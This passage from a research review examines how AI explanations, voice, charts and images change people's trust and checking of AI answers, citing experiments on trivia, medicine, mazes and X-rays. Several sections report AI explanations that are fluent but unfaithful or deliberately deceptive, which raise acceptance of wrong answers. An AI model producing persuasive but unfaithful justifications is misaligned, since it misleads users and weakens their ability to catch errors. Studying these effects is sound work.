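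Anthropic offers three explanations. The artifacts may look so polished and functional that further questions seem unnecessary. The tasks may be ones where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface. Or users may check the work outside the chat, by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague. Identification of missing context fell the most, which may also be because people who explain their goal and give examples at the start leave less context out.

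The data cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic did not measure how polished the artifacts were or compare polished and rough versions of the same work. Users also chose their own tasks, and the type of task probably affects how much people check. Biswas and Lin found unusually heavy scrutiny in 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing request. If many of the artifacts were documents, that could lower the amount of visible checking even if their appearance had no effect. The index also doesn't record how many artifacts contained errors, so it cannot show that users accepted more errors.

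### Which effects are causal

Steyvers and colleagues varied length and wording across the same questions, so their experiment gives causal evidence that longer explanations and more certain wording raise confidence. Changes in content may explain some of the effect. Randomised evidence also supports the claims that a detailed uncertainty diagram reduces checking and, less strongly, that warmth increases agreement. The advantage of medium-length answers and the lower rate of questioning for artifacts are only correlations.

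No single experiment here found both effects that the fourth premise predicts, less checking and more accepted errors. Participants who saw the diagram checked less but did not agree with the AI more often. Those who used the warm chatbot agreed with more of its wrong answers but did not detectably check less. Each experiment had about 200 participants, so either could have missed a moderate effect.

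## Explanations that help people judge and explanations that only persuade

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But in other experiments, explanations have helped people catch an AI's mistakes. The effect seems to depend largely on whether an explanation contains anything the reader can test.

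### A wrong answer explained in two ways

A bakery has to bake 100 loaves. Its only oven holds 24, and each batch takes 50 minutes. Someone asks a chatbot how long the baking will take, and it answers "about three and a half hours". It might add either of these explanations:

- **General remarks:** Baking time depends on the size of the oven and the length of each batch. Taking both into account, 100 loaves need about three and a half hours, which is normal for a small bakery.
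- **Calculation:** 100 loaves ÷ 24 per batch = 4.17 batches, and 4.17 × 50 minutes = 208 minutes.

The general remarks mention the relevant facts and sound informed, but they contain no step where a reader could find a mistake. The calculation's arithmetic is correct, but a reader may notice that a batch takes the full 50 minutes however few loaves are in it. The last four loaves need a fifth batch, so the baking takes 250 minutes, or four hours and ten minutes.

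If the chatbot had given the right answer, its general remarks could have stayed the same except for the number, but its calculation would have had to include the fifth batch. An explanation can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they can see something in it that tends to differ between the two. Otherwise, it can only make them more or less willing to accept answers in general.

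Whether people can check an explanation also depends on how closely they read and how much they know. Someone who skims a calculation may see only precise figures and feel reassured. A patient reading a rationale for a heart drug can tell only that it sounds medical, whereas a cardiologist may be able to check each claim.

### Why the reasons need not be the model's own

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, though people often assume it does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "explanation" only for details that support an answer. While preparing an experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a plausible paragraph each time. Because the researchers had supplied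 the answers, the paragraphs could not describe how the model had arrived at them.

When a chatbot explains an answer it chose, it writes text that fits the question and the answer. This text may match the computation that produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Even developers find this hard to test, and users have no access to the model's internal workings. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies at least partly explained how it worked, often because the replies set out steps or cited sources. Three who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

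An explanation can be useful without being faithful in this sense. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the maze experiments that Stanford HAI summarised. The researchers generated the answers and drew the routes themselves, without a working AI, but people could still follow a route and see whether it went through a wall.

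A faithful explanation can also be of little use. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed some people heatmaps with an AI's answers to visual puzzles. They made each heatmap by covering one patch of the puzzle at a time and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed, so the heatmaps reflected what had influenced the model. But people who saw heatmaps solved 55.0% of the puzzles, compared with 53.5% for people who saw only the answers. Knowing which parts of a picture influenced a model may help a developer check whether it relies on a misleading clue, but it doesn't tell a user whether the answer is right.

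### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight two-option factual questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly. Each question came with a reply from an invented assistant called Theta, and half of the replies were wrong. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three source links. Participants could open the links but could not search for themselves, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

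| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

The d′ values are rough calculations from the two rates. Some are negative because the researchers chose questions where the wrong answer tends to seem more plausible.

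Adding only an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. When the answer was wrong, the explanation also reduced the share of replies that made participants want to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. In this one experiment, participants therefore accepted more errors and showed less scrutiny, as the fourth premise predicts. However, the evidence about scrutiny is weaker than it looks. People are likely to ask "why?" after a bare answer, whereas an explanation has already answered that question, and participants knew they would get no reply to their questions.

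Explanations had a similar effect on people with some training in the subject. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases, each with five possible medicines, one of which was right. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the medicines, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The more points they gave the right medicine, the more money they earned for themselves and raised for patients. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw medical reasons for it. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.

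When the recommendation was right, students without an explanation gave the correct medicine an average of 87.4 points, and those with an explanation gave it 93.7, a gain of 6.3. When the recommendation was wrong, the averages were 14.3 without an explanation and 9.4 with one, a loss of 4.9. Explanations raised the overall average by 3.3 points because GPT-4o was right much more often than wrong.

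The explanations did the most harm to students who had been right before they saw the advice. When GPT-4o then recommended a wrong medicine, these students gave the correct one 35.7 points without an explanation and 21.3 with one. The explanations helped most when GPT-4o was right and students had started with a wrong choice. Those students gave the correct medicine 74.6 points without an explanation and 88.4 with one. So the explanations drew students towards GPT-4o's answer whether or not their first choice had been right.

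Some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points these students gave the correct medicine by 6.6 on average, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that combining explanations with probabilities backfires. But the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The students who saw probabilities also gave the correct medicine more points on average, both without explanations (18.2 against 10.4) and with them (11.6 against 7.3), and their higher starting point partly explains their larger drop.

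If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive ones should raise reliance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to use a table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Three groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they were right.

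Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance compared with the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. The researchers had expected reliance to rise and accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

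The explanations may have had an effect even though accuracy stayed steady. With only two possible answers, people are right when they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and its wrong predictions five percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 1.5, a net improvement of two points that an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

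The explanations also gave participants, who already had the table of facts, little to check. They could only highlight the facts that seemed to matter. No step-by-step argument can prove that a 17-year-old who studies five to ten hours a week will pass.

Persuasive wording is not a sign of sound reasoning. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), language models ranked high for how persuasive they seemed but low for logical quality, and the reverse was true for humans. People can also be swayed on subjects they know about. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Model-written arguments for or against an answer changed these ratings, even though readers could have relied on everyday knowledge.

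### Contradictions, gaps in logic and sources

Readers can detect some errors from the explanation alone. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it also listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with the self-contradicting explanations 69.7% of the time and with the other wrong ones 83.3% of the time.

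That comparison is based on three questions, and the contradictions arose by accident, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, seven in ten people accepted an answer that a careful reader could have rejected without opening any sources.

Gaps in logic can also reveal that an explanation is misleading. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate the truth of news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale, before and after seeing an AI's verdict on whether each was true. The researchers deliberately made half the verdicts wrong. Some people also saw reasons, which the researchers generated by using GPT-3, a model from 2020, to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...".

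A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons to the wrong verdict moved beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may not mean that the deceptive explanations were better written. People who already lean towards the truth can change their beliefs much more when an AI contradicts them than when it agrees with them.

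Deceptive explanations for false headlines persuaded people less when they were logically invalid, and belief was 0.35 points lower than with valid ones. An explanation is valid when its reasons, if true, would establish the verdict. GPT-3 supported a headline about a news channel's plans to expand by saying that the channel had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both claims could be true without the channel planning to expand.

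A reader can notice a gap like this without looking anything up, which is probably why invalid explanations were less convincing. But if an explanation gives false reasons that would establish its conclusion if they were true, the reader has to know or find out that they are false. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to reason logically, but this would not help against valid arguments from invented facts. In their data, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. The validity of an explanation also made a significant difference only for false headlines.

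An older experiment suggests that people do look for contradictions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge difficult claims. Some saw explanations from GPT-3.5, which reached the right verdict 78% of the time. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Those who still got the answer right had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

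Si and colleagues then showed people a case for each claim beside a case against it. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that the ordinary explanations got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. Seeing both sides made people more willing to reject GPT-3.5's original verdict, but no better at telling when it was wrong. If agreement with that verdict counts as acceptance, d′ was about 0.75 with either kind of explanation.

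Passages from Wikipedia worked slightly better, with a d′ of about 0.9, but people needed 2.5 minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta gave only an answer, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. These sources were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones might have done harm by making the reply look trustworthy.

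Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a correct answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route across the maze, drawn as a coloured line that went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

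Without the line, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no notable difference in the two smaller sizes. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes as well.

Most of this pattern makes sense if people check an answer only when the loss they expect to avoid outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, an error costs $5, and a check always finds an error. Checking then saves $1 on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than $1 worth of effort.

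If a small maze takes 20 cents' worth of effort to solve, it is worth checking the AI's exit whether or not a line marks the route to it. Suppose a large maze takes $3 worth of effort to solve but only 50 cents' worth to check by following the line. People should then check if they have the line and simply trust the AI if they don't. Written directions ("left, up, right...") that took $2 worth of effort to follow would not help. In the experiments, people did overrely less both when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned them more money.

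Effort is hard to measure in advance, so a researcher could always say that an explanation failed because it saved too little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly answer this objection with their fifth experiment, which measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easier and when the mazes were harder.

Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see a line cross a wall. Checking a prose explanation often takes much more work than reading it. In half a minute, a medical student can read GPT-4o's reasons for choosing a drug, but checking them may require a textbook or knowledge the student lacks. The explanation then makes the advice easier to understand but hardly any easier to check.

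### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues call it a "persuasion paradox" when fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on an AI without reliably making them more accurate. They first tested for it with 27 students who solved pattern puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. The students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

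Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. In this small sample, the explanation made participants more confident but not more accurate.

In two further experiments, each group of 20 students got a different kind of help with ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The first experiment had 100 students and used more pattern puzzles. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right 57.0% of the time. Students who saw the probability the model gave to each option did best, at 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, students with explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those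 with probabilities. The paper's revised discussion notes that these differences were not statistically significant, although the original abstract stated that explanations substantially suppressed recovery from errors.

The other experiment used ChatGPT-5 and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. There, 80 students gave very different results.

| Help with logic questions | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
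|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and recover from its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

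The effort of checking could account for the difference between the two tasks. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare each claim with the question. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble even counting the shapes in some puzzles. In the logic experiment, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which helps explain why probabilities helped less there. Each set had only four wrong answers, so one or two obvious mistakes could also have affected the results.

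The same account fits the other experiments reasonably well. Explanations helped people catch errors in logic questions and large mazes, where they had all the information they needed to check the answer. Explanations did not help with trivia and medicines, where checking required outside knowledge, or with predictions about income and grades, where nothing in the table could show whether a prediction was right. But only the maze experiments varied the effort of checking. For prose explanations, the evidence for this account comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

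### How large the harm is

The overall harm an explanation does depends heavily on the AI's error rate, which researchers often set higher in experiments than it would be in practice.

| Study and task | Model | Wrong answers | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 50% | Agreement up 11.0 points when the AI was right and 4.6 when it was wrong |
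| Danry and colleagues, headlines | GPT-3 | 50% | Wrong verdicts changed beliefs more |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | No significant change in accuracy |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic | ChatGPT-5 | 40% | Accuracy up 26.7 points when the AI was right and 20.0 when it was wrong |
| Marusich and colleagues, income and grades | GPT-4o | About 30% | More reliance, no detectable change in accuracy |
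| Khanna and colleagues, medicines | GPT-4o | 27% | Accuracy up 6.3 points when the AI was right, down 4.9 when it was wrong |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Simulated | 20% | Fewer wrong answers accepted |

Suppose an explanation adds G points to people's accuracy when the AI is right and takes away B points when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the explanation helps on average when

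p > B / (G + B).

For the medical students, explanations therefore help if the AI is right more than 44% of the time. In the trivia experiment without sources, the threshold is 29%. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, explanations that only persuade would raise the accuracy of most users. But a reviewer whose job is to catch errors should pay more attention to cases where the AI is wrong, especially the students who began with the right medicine and then moved away from it.

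Feedback might reduce the harm, because people who see that well-explained answers are often wrong could learn to give explanations less weight. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had no chance to learn this, and those in the maze experiments got feedback only during training. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, yet explanations still seemed to raise reliance on wrong predictions. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from. None of these experiments compared people who got feedback with people who did not.

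Nearly all the models in these experiments are old. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models but have not shown them to participants. They found the text similar enough to expect much the same results. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people will lose one of the few signs of error they could spot on their own.

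## Voice, images and other rich media

An AI system can supplement a written answer by reading it aloud, drawing a chart of it, or marking the part of a photograph it refers to. Each addition might make the answer more convincing, easier to check, or both. The best-known theory of rich media comes from research on how organisations communicate and does not cover trust or truth.

### Media richness theory

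Management researchers Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, define richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". A two-minute conversation that clears up a misunderstanding is richer than a week of memos that doesn't. In their ranking, face-to-face conversation is the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and finally documents made up of numbers. They explain the ranking by four criteria:

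- how quickly people can respond, and so check that they have understood;
- how many cues the medium carries, such as tone of voice and body language;
- how personal the communication is;
- how varied its language can be.

Daft and Lengel distinguish two problems that managers face. With uncertainty, the question is clear but nobody has the answer yet. If clerical staff are leaving, for example, managers can use a survey to find out why. With ambiguity, which Daft and Lengel call equivocality, people disagree about what the question is. Managers can't use a survey to settle whether their company should buy a competitor, so they have to talk until they share a view. Rich media suit ambiguous matters, while lean media work well for standard data and messages that everyone understands.

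Media richness theory is about how well a medium suits a task. It implies that speech is a poor way to present a table of tax rates, but not that listeners are more likely than readers to believe a wrong rate. Quick feedback might even help listeners find a mistake, because they can ask a question immediately.

Richness in Daft and Lengel's sense also differs from how much a message includes beyond the bare answer. They would rank a forty-page AI report with explanations and footnotes low because it is an impersonal document. A short typed exchange with a chatbot is richer in one respect, because it gives immediate feedback.

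### Social presence and "seeing is believing"

Two other theories come closer to explaining misplaced trust. Social presence theory, which John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set out in 1976, concerns how strongly a medium makes people feel that they are with someone else. Face-to-face conversation creates the strongest feeling and written text the weakest. But a person can enjoy the company of a lively voice and still doubt what it says.

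*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) explains how features of a medium affect whether people find its content credible. A feature such as video gives people a cue that brings to mind a rule of thumb, which they use to judge the content, often without noticing. In an interview with Project Information Literacy, Sundar summed up one such rule, the realism heuristic, as "seeing is believing". People trust what resembles the real world, so they trust things they can see more than things they only read about.

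Richer media can also reduce credibility under the same model. Viewers may find a flashy presentation distracting or suspect that it has little substance. A human-like voice may create social presence, which Sundar expects to help with emotional matters, but a machine-like interface may seem more objective, which should help with news. Sundar also notes several studies in which college-age participants rated educational or news content more favourably as text, with or without pictures, than as audio or video.

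Because the model includes rules of thumb that predict opposite effects, it can explain almost any result afterwards. To test it, researchers have to say in advance which rule a particular feature will bring to mind.

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages drawn from 72 clips, either as a short video or as a detailed transcript. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

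These clips were made by humans, but the distinction applies to AI answers too. Viewers may take an AI system's realistic picture of a flooded street as evidence of a flood, whereas an animated face announcing the flood only shows them someone saying it happened. The realism heuristic therefore gives a much better reason to expect undue belief in the picture than in the announcement.

### A human-like voice and a machine-like one

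*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more human voice makes an AI health adviser more influential. The 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence, then listened to advice and did both again. The advice agreed with their first choice half the time and contradicted it the other half.

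The researchers wrote the advice themselves, and no AI model answered the questions. One synthetic voice was expressive, with audible breaths and an occasional "ähm" (the participants heard German). The other was flat and low-pitched. Apart from the "ähm", the wording of each recommendation was the same in both voices.

When the advice contradicted their diagnosis, people changed it in 45.7% of trials, compared with 1.2% when the advice agreed. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points on a seven-point scale after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. The small drop is an average across two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became less confident, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

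The voice had no detectable effect on changes of diagnosis, confidence or decision time. The null result is fairly informative for confidence, where the gap between the effects of agreement and disagreement differed between the voices by an estimated −0.05 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.24). The estimate for changes of diagnosis is much less precise, partly because people changed their minds in only 4 of the 324 trials where the advice agreed with them.

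Participants did notice the difference, rating the expressive voice as more human-like, warm, pleasant and trustworthy, though no more competent. Higher trust ratings again did not come with greater reliance. More lifelike voices could still affect reliance, because participants rated both voices as fairly artificial. The "ähm" may also have offset the effect of the warmth, since listeners use hesitations to judge how sure a speaker is.

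Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice did influence people's choices, even though the options stayed the same. Voice style may therefore matter in some settings. But the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cannot show whether either voice led people to accept more errors, because the researchers did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect and did not include a written version for comparison.

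### The same words in speech and in text

Few experiments give people the same AI content as both speech and text. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Voorveld and colleagues (2025) found synthetic speech more persuasive than equivalent text when it responded to what the user had said. The paper also cites research in which synthetic speech gave a stronger impression of a person than text did, even when listeners knew it was artificial. If speech makes true and false claims equally more persuasive, however, people will accept more of both without becoming worse at telling them apart.

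A simulation points the other way, but it contains no evidence about people. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, generated 360 artificial data points to compare spoken and written explanations. They defined comprehension efficiency as

information retained ÷ mental effort,

and trust calibration error as the average distance between a user's trust and the system's probability of being right. In the simulation, text did better on comprehension and voice had the lower calibration error. Both results depend on the numbers the researchers assumed for how people respond to each medium.

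Raising trust does not always reduce calibration error, the gap between a user's trust and the system's accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time. If a voice raises a user's trust from 60% to 70%, the error shrinks from 20 points to 10. If it raises another user's trust from 85% to 95%, the error grows from 5 points to 15. Rajhans and Khawarey say that voice may raise trust without raising accuracy, so designers cannot use its advantage in their simulation to predict what would happen with real users.

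A more practical worry is that speech is harder to check than text. A reader can skim a written answer, go back to a figure in the second paragraph, and compare the text with a source, while a listener hears the words in order and at the speaker's pace. At 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes two minutes, and a listener who wants to hear one number again has to replay the answer or ask. Comparing two spoken answers requires remembering one of them.

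Speech therefore makes checking harder, so people may do it less. A user who is cooking or driving may have no practical way to check. An on-screen transcript would remove most of this disadvantage for anyone who can look at it. But none of the experiments above measured how often listeners and readers opened a source, so it remains a plausible inference that speech reduces scrutiny.

### How another channel can supply evidence

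Adding sound or pictures can also help people spot what is false. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. People did better with audio and video than with only a transcript, and they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what the politician said. The same fabrications were harder to spot with a synthetic voice than with a voice actor.

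Richer media helped people judge whether a politician had really given a speech, because a mismatch between lips and sound, or an odd rhythm, is evidence of a fake. Those cues don't show whether what was said is accurate. A chatbot's synthetic voice normally reads out a wrong tax rule exactly as it would a right one, so the sound doesn't help the listener tell which it is.

Signal detection theory makes the difference precise. Suppose two channels give independent clues about whether an output is correct, and a person weighs them as well as possible. Their joint discrimination is then

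d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

If a text explanation alone allows a d′ of 0.5 and an image alone allows 1.0, a person using both can reach about 1.1. If a voice that sounds the same for right and wrong answers replaces the image, its d′ is zero and the total stays at 0.5, but the voice may still make the person more willing to accept any answer. A channel can also provide some evidence while making the whole output seem more credible than that evidence justifies.

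The clues that media are artificial can disappear as technology improves. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any part of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. The recordings were real, fully synthetic, or a mix of the two. Listeners detected the fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

That result partly reflects caution, because a listener who marks few recordings as fake will miss most synthetic speech but get most real speech right. The same listeners rated the quality of real and synthetic recordings differently, so they apparently heard some difference but did not treat it as a reason to call a recording fake.

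### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Medical images offer a better test of whether added media help people judge an AI's answers, because a doctor can compare the explanation with the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays for which an AI system had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and judged whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70%.

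For 20 of the X-rays, participants saw only the suggestion. For the others, they also saw one of three explanations, in sets of 20:

- a text explanation, from a model trained on real radiology reports;
- a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction;
- both the text and the map.

The researchers presented these as four AI systems, although the same image classifier made all the predictions. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. The ratings mattered because a wrong suggestion can come with mostly correct remarks about the image, and a right suggestion with inaccurate ones.

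Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect suggestions separately.

| Case | Accuracy with text alone, compared with maps alone | Accuracy with text alone, compared with text and map |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong | 6.2 points lower | 7.3 points lower |
| The AI was right, but its explanation was poor | 6.6 points higher | 5.7 points higher |

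Text explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI. People agreed 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions. This hurt them when the AI was wrong and helped them when it was right but badly explained. Text was most harmful when the suggestion was wrong but the explanation contained comparatively accurate information, which made people about 10 percentage points more likely to agree than with no explanation.

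Adding the map to the text reduced overreliance, so more media does not always mean more trust. One likely reason is that a map can expose a mistake at a glance. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor has an obvious reason to doubt the suggestion. Kayser and colleagues found that people used poor maps to detect the AI's errors. They suggest that the text led to overreliance because it sounded assertive or human-like, but they did not vary its tone, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

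Maps could also mislead people. When the quality of the map did not match the correctness of the suggestion, people were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. A sensible-looking map gives people a reason to believe a wrong diagnosis. Combining text and maps worked best when the explanation was good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones. People who saw both were then 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text, and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only maps.

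The participants' preferences would have been a bad guide for a designer. On average they ranked the text system first and the map system last, behind even the one with no explanation. They also thought the map system was about 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate. They spent longer on each X-ray with text than with no explanation (42.8 seconds versus 36.0), but evidently they could read an explanation without checking it.

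### Charts that look clear

A chart can help people check an AI's claim by showing the numbers behind it, but the AI may have drawn the chart badly. Suppose sales rise from 96 units to 100. If the vertical axis starts at zero, the second bar is about 4% taller than the first. If it starts at 95, the second bar is five times as tall, and a reader who doesn't check the axis may be sure that sales rose sharply.

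In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data or design use ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars. ChatGPT produced 178 charts over 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 hard to use. They found an average of nearly two design flaws per chart, most often missing units, unsuitable labels and axes that did not start at zero.

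Participants were still fairly satisfied, with an average rating of 3.93 out of 5. In interviews, eight of the 20 linked their trust to how clear the charts seemed. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that participant's charts averaged 2.4 flaws each. Several others said they did not fully trust ChatGPT, yet the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data across all 60 sessions.

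Some important choices were invisible in the finished chart. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but the trends ran in opposite directions because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Either choice can be reasonable, but the participants could not have worked out which one ChatGPT had made by studying the lines alone.

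Participants wrote down 11 incorrect conclusions, ten of which came from charts with design problems. None was copied from ChatGPT's text, so participants had misread the charts themselves. Each session called for three to five conclusions, so only roughly 4% to 6% of the total were wrong, even though participants rarely checked.

Lee and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same information as text or a table, so they cannot show that charts increased trust. Their study is better evidence that these outputs are hard to check. When ChatGPT interprets a chart it has drawn, the chart is both evidence for the interpretation and another output to check. A novice who compares the two may find that they agree because both rest on the same bad choice.

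### When the user cannot see the image

For blind users, a description often replaces the image it describes. A sighted person can quickly check the sentence "The milk expires on 12 June" against a photograph of the carton. A blind person who hears the same sentence may have no independent way to check it, so how hard an output is to verify depends on the user as well as the output.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI, a phone app feature that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Its replies were typically more than ten times as long as the users' messages. Participants tried various ways to shorten the replies and focus them on the details they needed, and they wanted some way to verify the replies when the stakes were high.

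Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, cite an earlier study in which blind and low-vision people who believed an image recogniser were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. In another, blind users often blamed their own photograph for a low-stakes mistake instead of the model. Blind people can check a system, for example by testing it on something they already know, using another sense, asking a sighted person or trying a second app, but these checks take extra effort, and two apps may disagree.

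Liu and colleagues built a map that makes an AI's answers about an area easier to check. The user moves a finger over a laptop's trackpad, which represents the whole area. A hum grows louder as the finger nears a building, and the trackpad vibrates when the finger reaches it. The user can also ask questions aloud, and a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers them. If the answer is that the theatre is north-east of the station, the user can check by feeling for both places on the trackpad.

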